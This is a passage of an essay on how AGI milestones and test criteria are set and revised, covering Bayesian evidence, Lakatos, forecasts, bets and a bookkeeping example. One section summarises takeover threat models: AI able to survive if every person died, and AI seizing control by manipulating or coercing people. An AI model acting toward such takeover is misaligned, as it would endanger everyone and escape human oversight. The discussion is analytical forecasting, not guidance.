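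In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) defends some revision of the goalposts. He concedes that the accusation of moving them is often fair, because people forget how far AI has come in ten years. But if somebody had shown him Gemini 3, Google's new model at the time of writing, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers had solved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he had thought were the last obstacles. Yet AI companies still earned only a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars a year that knowledge workers earn. He concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

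Patel's goal has hardly changed. He still wants AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, but he has changed his mind about which abilities would be enough to do that. He calls this a change in his definition of AGI.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. A biologist told him over dinner that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. In Patel's view, the researcher overlooked why employers value people, who don't need a special training programme for each lab's way of preparing slides and each new small task.

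Patel's evidence is mostly economic, so it depends on why AI companies earn so little compared with knowledge workers. Others attribute the gap to the slow spread of any new technology. Patel calls this "cope" and answers, following the writer Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants fit into an economy very quickly. He argues that an AI worker should be even easier to hire, since it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself.

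This answer works well for a system that can do a whole job, because a company could use it to fill a vacancy. It works less well for a system that can do half of every job, because a company would have to divide up the work differently to use it, and hiring immigrants doesn't require that. So the low revenue was strong evidence that AGI in Patel's sense had not arrived, but weaker evidence of how far away it was.

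Patel also expects to revise his test again. He predicts that by 2030, AI companies will have made real progress on learning from experience and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will be saying AGI needs something more. He has said what would satisfy him, and his forecast will prove wrong if AI automates all knowledge work before then, so he is not simply refusing ever to be satisfied, as an uncharitable reader might think.

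### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

Patel's reasoning can be expressed with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. A pass is good evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability would usually fail. The theorem can be used to calculate how much a pass should raise the probability that a system has it.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new system can reason generally. You also think that a general reasoner would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and that a narrow system, one that can't reason generally, would pass only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would reason generally, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 narrow systems, 45 would pass. General reasoners would therefore make up 90 of the 135 systems that pass, or 67%, so a pass would raise your belief that the new system can reason generally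 from 10% to 67%.

Then somebody discovers a narrow way to pass the test, such as Deep Blue's search, and you now think a narrow system would pass 80% of the time. The same 90 general reasoners pass, but so do 720 of the 900 narrow systems. Only 90 of the 810 systems that pass, or 11%, reason generally, so passing is almost no evidence of general reasoning.

The table gives the belief after a pass for two people, one who starts at 10% and one who starts at 50%.

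| Chance that a narrow system passes | Belief after a pass, starting at 10% | Belief after a pass, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 95% |
| 50% | 17% | 64% |
| 80% | 11% | 53% |

Someone who said in 1990 that a chess champion would probably be a general reasoner, and in 1998 that the next champion probably would not be, may have kept the same standard and learned that the second number in the calculation was wrong. The table also shows why two honest people can disagree about the same pass, since the person who started at 50% ends up more convinced in every row.

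The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a related principle called severe testing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it as the idea that a claim gains credibility when it passes a test that would very probably have found a flaw if there had been one. The test in the example stops being severe, even though its questions and pass mark stay the same, because the share of narrow systems it catches falls from 95% to 20%.

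A stubborn critic can abuse this calculation with a circular argument, assuming that the new system is narrow, observing that it passed, and concluding that narrow systems can pass. The evidence for a narrow route therefore has to be independent of the critic's opinion of the system. For chess it came from IBM's engineers, who knew what they had built. For the Winograd sentences it came from experiments by Elazar and colleagues, and for the conversation game it came partly from ELIZA's score. The evidence on ARC-AGI is weaker, since it rests largely on Gemini having learned the colour code.

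The calculation also covers one test at a time, and critics tend to dismiss passes one at a time. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), quoted on the blog Rad Geek, Scott Alexander wrote that any single advance feels like a cheap trick, while many advances together make the critics look guilty of moving the goalposts. He agreed with both reactions, but on sober reflection he suspected that researchers had broken intelligence into pieces that are not themselves intelligent.

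The arithmetic gives the second reaction some support. Suppose a system passes five tests, each of which a general reasoner would pass 90% of the time and a narrow system 50% of the time. If we start out 10% confident that the system is a general reasoner, a single pass would raise that only to 17%. If the tests are independent, passing all five raises it to 68%, about as much as the one severe test did. A critic who can explain away each pass can therefore still be wrong to ignore all five together. This strengthens the argument in the *Nature* essay, which relies on many kinds of evidence from the same models.

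But the tests may well not be independent. The exams, olympiad problems and coding tasks that language models do well on are all short and easy to mark, and companies can train for them in much the same way. If one narrow method is enough to pass all five tests, then five passes are little more evidence than one. Checking this requires trying the system on a different kind of task, such as a job that lasts a month.

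### Neptune and the epicycles

Most people who revise a test don't state probabilities, so it helps to have a way of judging the revision itself. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from spring 2026, takes one from Lakatos. It names an honest revision after the false summit in hill walking, a point that looks like the top until you reach it.

Lakatos asked when scientists may reasonably protect a theory from evidence against it. In the essay's example, ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding epicycles, small extra circles in the paths of the planets, to fit their observations. The additions explained old observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws required, his followers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found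 Neptune.

Both groups had adjusted a theory to save it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos called a series of such adjustments progressive if each new version predicts something new and unexpected, and some of these predictions turn out to be true. Otherwise, he called the series degenerating. He especially criticized people who resolve a contradiction by reinterpreting their words so that the theory claims less than before.

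According to the essay, the justification for changing an AI test depends on whether the person who rejects the old test replaces it with something that could turn out wrong. A critic who says only "that wasn't real reasoning" has made an ad hoc change to protect their view from the result.

The essay counts ARC-AGI as progressive because Chollet started from a theory of intelligence and each new version names abilities that the last one missed. With the third version, ARC Prize in effect predicted that models that had nearly mastered the grid puzzles would do badly at games without instructions, and at first they did. It also predicted that people would still be more efficient than machines that could finish the games, but that prediction had failed by September 2026. By Lakatos's standard, a revision that makes a failed prediction is still better than one that makes no predictions.

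A sceptic can object that the first of these successes came too easily. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so it is no surprise that AI does badly on the tasks it chooses. A bolder prediction would be about something the designers did not select for, such as whether a model that fails the games will also do badly with office software it has never seen.

WinoGrande has the same weakness. Sakaguchi and colleagues in effect predicted, correctly, that removing hidden patterns would hurt RoBERTa but not people. But their filter relied on RoBERTa itself, so some of the fall in its score was inevitable. The later suspicion that models could work out pronouns without being able to use the same knowledge elsewhere was a riskier claim. The car-wash question gives it some support, because nobody wrote that question to fit the theory.

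After Deep Blue, Hofstadter narrowed what "thinking" covers, which is close to the reinterpretation Lakatos disliked. McCarthy's criticism ruled out more possible outcomes because it included a prediction about Go, and AlphaGo later confirmed part of that prediction.

Whether a revision is progressive or degenerating doesn't settle whether it is right. In 1974 Lakatos's follower Peter Urbach, with his encouragement, judged that explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that younger generations scored far higher than their parents and grandparents, which heredity couldn't explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead.

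The same could happen with AI. Someone who has insisted since 1997 that machines don't really understand, and who has never made a successful prediction, could still turn out to be right. Lakatos also admitted that finding out whether a new prediction holds may take an indefinite time, and people arguing about AI tests seldom wait that long.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, posed him a dilemma. If scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, they will throw away some that would have recovered. If they need not act on the judgment that a programme is degenerating, making that judgment hardly differs from letting people believe what they like. Lakatos replied that his job was to appraise programmes, not to give advice, but that supporters of a failing programme must admit its failures.

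Admitting that a prediction was wrong or that a test was passed is a modest duty, but a useful one. Hofstadter admitted that his guess about chess was wrong, and Kocijan and colleagues admitted that machines had beaten a test that some of them had designed. Commentators who have never predicted anything have nothing to admit, which is another reason to prefer critics who have been wrong in public.

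The essay also has an example that Lakatos's conditions don't fit well. A student in the writer's seminar had made friends online, entirely through text. When the class discussed whether an AI companion could be a friend in the same way, the student realised that these friendships had always included the assumption that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other's home. A friend who came close without getting in touch would have caused hurt. That assumption can't hold for an AI companion, and the student hadn't known it mattered until making the comparison.

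It is hard to say what novel fact this new criterion predicts. A better check is to apply it to people. Two pen-friends who can never meet because one is in prison for life would fail the criterion if it requires actual meetings, but might pass if it requires only that they would meet if they could. If the student would still call them friends, the criterion needs rewording. A critic who applies a requirement to machines but waives it for every person who fails it probably deserves the accusation of moving the goalposts.

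### Vague goals seen from far away and close up

In some cases where the standard seems to have changed, people may never have agreed on one. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s the term had a clear use. It distinguished the systems of the day, which each did one thing such as reading postcodes or catching credit-card fraud, from far more capable ones that someone might build one day. Nobody needed to say exactly which kind of system they meant, because every version was far beyond what existed.

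Distance has this effect on ordinary directions too. From 100 km away, two towns 10 km apart lie within 6 degrees of each other, so a driver can head toward both. When the driver is 5 km short of the midpoint between them, one town is 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right. Two passengers bound for different towns, who had agreed about the route all day, will now disagree, though neither has changed destination.

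If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then to a person, it might have met every definition of AGI at about the same time. Real systems have uneven abilities, so they meet different definitions at different times. Toner notes that serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was ten years away or more. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was plainly general, unlike earlier systems. She recommends naming more specific milestones instead.

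Her argument makes the accusation of moving the goalposts harder to prove. A person who wanted "AGI" in 2006 and says in 2026 that they meant a machine able to hold down a job may be describing the hope they always had. But anyone can use the same argument as an excuse, claiming afterwards to have meant the stricter version. Old writings can sometimes show what people meant. The earliest definitions of AGI already included industrial work and learning to solve new problems, so people who ask for either today are not adding a new requirement.

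### Lowering the bar

Critics also accuse companies of moving the goalposts closer. In 2023 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind wrote that AGI was not far off, by which he meant better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted a bar too high for most humans to pass, and that this showed how much progress there had been. Marcus replied that Legg had lowered the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. Marcus's own definition, which Legg had accepted, required reliability, and he thought that beating untrained people most of the time was a much weaker demand. He compared it to buying a calculator that is merely better than the average human at sums.

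Marcus is right that the wording changed, but the case against Legg is not strong. Legg's version still covers virtually all cognitive tasks, and the calculator comparison sets a standard that no person meets. Marcus himself said that ordinary people could not do two of the five tasks in the bet he had offered Elon Musk, so Legg's complaint about the high bar also had some basis.

Companies have motives that most critics lack. A low bar lets a firm announce a historic achievement along with its new product, and for some years setting one could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Less obvious interests may also matter. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a survey in which researchers from different groups largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence, but those whose goal was to create intelligent systems were more likely to call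 current systems intelligent. Perhaps they wanted to believe they had succeeded, or perhaps people who already thought the systems intelligent were more likely to take up that goal. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

Lakatos's question applies to people who lower the bar as much as to those who raise it. Anyone who declares that AGI has arrived, using a definition that current systems already meet, should be able to say what else we should see if that is true. Much should follow under the older meanings, such as companies handing whole jobs over to AI, but very little follows if AGI means "generally smarter than people in conversation". The announcement therefore gives people a reason to expect consequences that the definition doesn't support.

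To address motives on both sides, Aguilera Briones proposes that a definition of AGI should let independent, competent evaluators settle whether a system meets it, in a way that resists control by anyone with a stake in the verdict. The AGI clause failed this requirement when OpenAI's own board made the decision, and came closer once an outside panel had to confirm it. Huang's and Brockman's announcements included no criteria that evaluators could apply.

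## Choosing criteria that follow the original concern

Independent evaluators can't fix a milestone that measures the wrong thing, so someone must first choose criteria that fit what people were worried about. Steve Newman, a software engineer, tried to write such criteria in 2023 in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. He thought that no single test could still settle whether machines think, and that the more urgent question was now when and how AI will affect the world.

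In Newman's view, a good milestone is clearly defined and easy to evaluate, and it indicates a real effect on the economy or society. It directly measures what people care about, unlike the bar exam, which is only a proxy for practising law. It also rules out what he calls degenerate solutions, which fit the wording but miss the point.

Newman uses published fiction as his example of a degenerate solution. A program called Racter wrote *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, poems and imagined conversations published in 1984. It would have met the milestone "an AI writes a published book", although it interested people only because a computer had written it. Newman therefore excludes any result that people publish for its novelty. He would also wait for several successes in different fields, since the first few might be luck.

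These requirements are hard to satisfy together. Chess games and exams are easy to score because they leave out most of the world, and for the same reason a machine can often master them by narrow methods. Newman noticed that AI had often beaten expectations on artificial problems but had consistently fallen short of them on driving cars. So most of his milestones are real tasks, such as fixing faults in public software projects or doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Another is a business letting a language model decide on refunds while talking to customers. In 2023, a customer could claim to be a wizard whose spell required a refund, and the model might accept the claim. A company that gave AI this job with no more supervision than an employee gets would be risking its own money on the model's ability to handle such customers.

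### Measures that spoil themselves

Unlike artificial tasks, real tasks have the drawback that AI changes their supply. Suppose a website lists 100 freelance jobs and AI can do 60. Those 60 soon disappear, because freelancers or customers use AI to do them. The 40 that AI can't do stay listed, so the share of open jobs that AI can do falls to zero. If a better system can do 20 of those 40, they disappear too and the share falls back to zero, although AI can now do 80 of the original 100.

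Newman calls such milestones self-polluting and admitted that he could not fully correct for the problem. One remedy, which David Glazer suggested to him, is to count finished jobs. If AI did its 60 and people did 20 of the others, AI's share of the finished work would be 60 out of 80, or 75%. This share measures the combined work of all the available AI tools, some time after they began doing it, so it can't be used to examine a new model before release. The share can also be inflated, much as the share of code can. If customers post 120 trivial extra jobs because AI does them almost for free, it rises to 180 out of 200, or 90%, even though no freelancer has lost any more work.

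Researchers could also freeze the list by keeping a copy of today's open requests and trying each new model on them. Newman thought this impractical for software projects, because researchers can't keep the same volunteers judging whether a fix is acceptable, and the solutions would gradually leak into the text that models train on. Glazer also pointed out that the market would still show some traces, such as a change in the kinds of work customers post and what they pay. Prices may be the most useful trace. If the going rate for a translated page drops from $40 to $2, translators have been affected even if the number of open jobs looks the same.

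By Newman's own count, only two of his milestones met every requirement: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and doing the laundry. The Putnam is a doubtful choice, since people care about the score mostly as a sign of something else. Laundry is better because the test measures exactly what people want, which is clean clothes, but a robot could do the laundry in any home and still be unable to do most jobs.

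### Naming the change and its trigger

Another way to stay close to a concern is to begin with the change one expects and work back to whatever would set it off. Toner recommends this to people who use "AGI" to mean that everything will be different afterwards. They should say which milestone they think will bring the change, and why. She gives four examples:

- Fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing speed.
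- AI as adaptable as people could cause enormous job losses that never reverse.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people for energy or chips, and so could do without them.
- AI that is conscious, or has moral status for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

These could arrive in any order, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Employment figures are relevant to the second but not the fourth. Giving the reason also lets others challenge it. Someone who expects automated research to cause an explosion has to explain why a shortage of computing power wouldn't prevent it.

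Even a specific milestone such as automated research needs a definition, and Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, has tried two. In January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, she proposed counting research as automated when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She gave this a 10% chance by the end of the year. By August she preferred "parity", the point at which firing all those people would hurt the company less than giving up its AI agents. No company will run either experiment, but its managers could probably say which loss would hurt more.

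Some forecasters define the milestone by its effects, using "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition follows the original concern directly, and a system can't meet it through tricks because the transition has to happen. But it leaves unclear which system qualifies. Suppose the models of 2030 would have transformed the economy in twenty years without any further progress, but the models of 2033 do it in four. The later models cause the transition, even though the earlier ones would have been enough.

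The larger problem with using economic growth as a criterion is that it shows change late. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year. At 3%, an economy takes about 24 years to double, and a minister looking at one year's figures would have seen nothing remarkable. Toner suggests more vivid signs for people who expect a radically different world, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. These signs make it clear how much somebody expects, but by the time they appeared it would be too late to prepare.

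### If every person died

Cotra has worked out the idea of self-sufficient AI in more detail than Toner. In Planned Obsolescence she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power stations and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the systems would have to repair whatever wore out. To grow, they would eventually need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them. In the longer run they would need new science to deal with material shortages and the changes their own industry made to the climate.

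Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because her work concerns whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming able to maintain themselves would not survive either. But she accepts that AI might seize control while it still needed people for physical work, by manipulating or coercing them, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

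Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If engineers kept maintaining the power stations by hand, AI might be clever enough to survive without people but lack the robots to do it. Cotra counts this in the milestone's favour. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own plants as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doesn't expect this really disagrees with her about the future. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient population more likely than not within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that view absurd.

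The weakness of this criterion is that nobody can run the test. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the labour and it is unclear whether the few remaining people are essential. Partial trials might help, such as running a chip factory without people for a month, but somebody would still have to judge what would go wrong in the second year.

### A vague deadline or a crisp proxy

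Toby Ord thinks that for some decisions a vague threshold is better than a precise one. He wants to know how soon work on the dangers of AI must produce results, so he forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is at least doubling the pace of scientific progress. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he gives a median of 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a hundred.

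He could have forecast something crisper, such as the year when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs now done entirely remotely. But he would then also have to forecast how that year relates to his deadline. Even if the remote-work date were certain to be 2036, a deadline up to six years before or after it could fall anywhere from 2030 to 2042, and the remote-work date is far from certain. The crisp version also gives too much weight to the last few jobs. A forecaster would have to think hard about jobs where clients insist on a human adviser or the law requires one, although these cases have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

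Ord's critics reply that his threshold only replaces one vague term with another. He has offered several markers for it, including the point at which AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and these could arrive many years apart. People may argue over whether AI "could take over" for as long as they have argued over AGI. And nobody can tell at the time whether an unemployed person is permanently unemployable. Ord agrees that the markers could arrive at different times, but says he knows of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose.

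His defence works best for people deciding for themselves. Somebody choosing between a doctorate and a job that starts next month needs only a rough idea of how long there is. It works badly when two parties have to act on the same threshold, as OpenAI and Microsoft found, and the same problem would arise in the treaty against superintelligence that Ord favours. Two governments that promised to stop short of "transformative" AI would need a limit that inspectors could check, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, even though that would be a poor measure of danger.

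### Whether any threshold brings the change

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a threshold of ability is worth looking for. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion made it obvious that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the world immediately. They argue that the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately consequential. If a company announced it tomorrow, they say, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

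Kapoor and Narayanan think the definitions that matter are those based on impact, mainly because inventions take decades to spread. Electricity and computers brought large gains only after firms had developed products, trained staff and reorganised, and lawmakers had adjusted the rules. They also separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the system can show that. They think people can apply definitions based on impact only in retrospect.

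Ord's interview gives them some unexpected support. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might need between six months and twenty years, depending on the job, to learn what a senior lawyer or manager learns from experience, because it can't live through a business cycle any faster than people can.

The strongest reply is that AI research itself may be an exception. Most of the delays that Kapoor and Narayanan describe arise when other industries adopt AI. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical limits would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since it faces few consumer rules and is already trying to automate itself. The quick rise in AI's share of the code at Anthropic fits her view. If automated research then produced much better systems, a threshold crossed inside a few companies could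 matter to everybody before most offices had reorganised.

Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this. They write in their essay that unlimited speedups are possible and that early warnings of them are important, but that definitions of AGI don't provide such warnings. Narayanan kept the exception in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), while maintaining that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. So both sides have a use for a milestone if it concerns AI research.

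The argument also proves less than the title suggests. Doctors treat blood pressure above a set figure because they have to decide whom to treat, although nothing sudden happens to a patient at that figure. A threshold for AI can be useful in the same way, if people agree beforehand what to do when a system crosses it.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Betting is one way to fix criteria in advance. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AGI forecast in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. According to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Musk never answered two later offers of a million dollars. Marcus made one after Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would outsmart any single person by about the end of 2025, and the other after Musk predicted in August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end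 of 2027.

Miles Brundage did accept, and *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, listed ten tasks on 30 December 2024. Four are roughly within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two call for an expert: writing legal briefs that cite only real cases and building a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines. The last four are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check.

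Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. Brundage's odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Both men have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charity.

The rules avoid some of the problems with earlier tests. The judges ask whether AI could do a task with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task doesn't fail because no company bothered to try it, as may be happening with Montezuma's Revenge on Metaculus. Ten separate specialist systems don't count. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks from Marcus's earlier lists, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robots.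 After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they made it easier, though Marcus had nothing to gain from the change. The papers may now rely only on theorems that formal libraries already contain, or nearly so, and AI has to translate all 20.

The pass mark of eight is very high. A system that did all six of the easier tasks could do what most adults and many professionals can, but Brundage would still lose unless it also did two of the hardest four. Both men agree that a score of eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Because the pass mark is so high, a score of seven would be weak evidence against it.

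In January 2025, soon after the bet was made, 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the items on his earlier list before 2030. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor, who scores such forecasts every year, judged this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

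On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, and its results on ARC-AGI-3 and translation of the Navier–Stokes proof now make zero look too low. Neither result meets the exact terms, because ARC-AGI-3's games are small and one proof isn't 20 out of 20, but a judge might count the Navier–Stokes solution itself as a discovery of Nobel quality.

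If AI can't write prize-winning books and screenplays by the end of 2027, Brundage can win only if it succeeds at all eight of the other tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

Sceptics can also bet on AI's effects instead of its abilities. The writer deBoer offered such a bet in February 2026 (*I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*) because he was tired of claims about what AI will do and wanted to see what it is doing. An older offer from Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*) combined the two kinds. Its criteria included benchmark scores in mathematics and programming, a robot that washes and puts away the dishes at close to human speed without breaking any, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

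### Pairs of easy and hard criteria

A bet with one pass mark gives a single answer at the end. Cotra's January forecasts are more informative because she set an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She scored the forecasts early, in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

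| Area | Easier task (80%) | By mid-August | Harder task (20%) | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | met | play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | not met |
| Organising | a child's party for about 20 | unclear | a wedding for 100 | far from met |
| Video | a coherent four-minute film | close | a ten-minute film fit for a festival | not met |
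| Designing games | a passable two-hour visual novel | probably met | a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best | not met |
| Mathematics | the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | met | a paper for a top journal | met "in spirit" |

If Cotra's judgement was good, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by December. Because she set a probability for each task, the results could suggest that she had expected too much, if AI failed easier tasks, or too little, if it completed harder ones. She concluded that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

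The mathematics paper is an awkward case. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the papers themselves. She said the criterion's wording left the result ambiguous, but she counted it because she had been thinking of the mathematics when she wrote the criterion. A critic could call this generous to AI, though she published both the wording and her reason.

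Cotra also found faults in the design. The two video tasks were too close in difficulty, since making four coherent minutes may be most of the work of making a good ten-minute film. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too. Two AI models did a lot of the scoring and sometimes disagreed. Claude Fable thought that AI had probably already organised a child's party somewhere, while OpenAI's Sol found no evidence of it, and Cotra sided with Sol.

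People can also commit in advance to how far a result would change their minds. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil put numbers on how much various milestones would shift their forecasts. Although they expected AGI at very different times, all three agreed that they would expect it substantially sooner if AI became much better at transferring what it had learnt to new tasks, for example from one genre of video game to another.

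### A college that teaches bookkeeping

Work is the easiest concern to turn into criteria. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave AI tasks from their own job and forecast when it would do each one well enough to use. One task was to rebuild the web interface of a complicated economic model. Claude Code produced an interface that ran but was full of factual errors. The researcher forecast a 10% chance that AI would succeed on the first attempt by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

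One person's list isn't enough for a whole occupation. Suppose a college is deciding whether to keep its two-year bookkeeping course and worries that graduates won't find work. It fears that small firms will stop hiring junior bookkeepers, probably because a system can keep a small firm's books without help for less than a bookkeeper costs. An accounting exam would be a poor test of such a system because it supplies all the figures, and much of the real job is finding them. Dwarkesh Patel has a better test, which Taylor's list includes. It is whether AI can do his small firm's taxes from start to finish, including tracking down receipts on various websites and pestering people for invoices. His median date for that is 2028.

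The college could use four criteria together.

| Criterion | What would count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI keeps the books of 50 randomly chosen local firms for three months, and accountants who don't know who did the work find no more serious errors than in a bookkeeper's | yearly events such as an audit, and firms that won't use AI however good it is |
| Trust | a fifth of local firms let AI make payments with no more checking than an employee gets | firms that trust it unwisely, and bookkeepers who stay on to do other work |
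| Price | the cost of a month's bookkeeping for a ten-person firm falls by half | bookkeepers who keep their jobs by using AI to serve twice as many firms |
| Hiring | vacancies for junior bookkeepers fall by half compared with similar office jobs | students who have already enrolled, and jobs that survive under a new title |

Choosing the 50 firms at random from all local firms, including those that already use AI, keeps the ability test from becoming biased toward work that AI can't do. If the college asked only firms looking for a bookkeeper, it would soon miss the firms that had given the work to AI. Comparing bookkeeping vacancies with those for similar jobs helps to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession.

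Hiring is the measure closest to the concern, but it is also the last to change. If vacancies collapse in 2029, the students who enrolled in 2027 will be graduating and those who enrolled in 2028 will be halfway through. To protect these students, the college has to act on the ability trial, even though its connection with jobs is less certain. It could follow Cotra and set two levels. If AI matches the bookkeepers at 10 of the 50 firms, the college adds lessons on supervising AI. If AI matches them at 45, the college stops admitting students until it has seen the next year's prices.

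The college should also write down what it will conclude if the criteria give conflicting results. AI might pass at 45 firms while prices and hiring stay the same for three years. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this, because firms take time to reorganise, but it could also mean that the trial left out part of the job that owners value, such as having somebody to ring when the tax office writes. Asking the firms that turned AI down would help show which explanation is right. If most said they would switch as soon as their accounting software allowed it, the college would have reason to stay closed.
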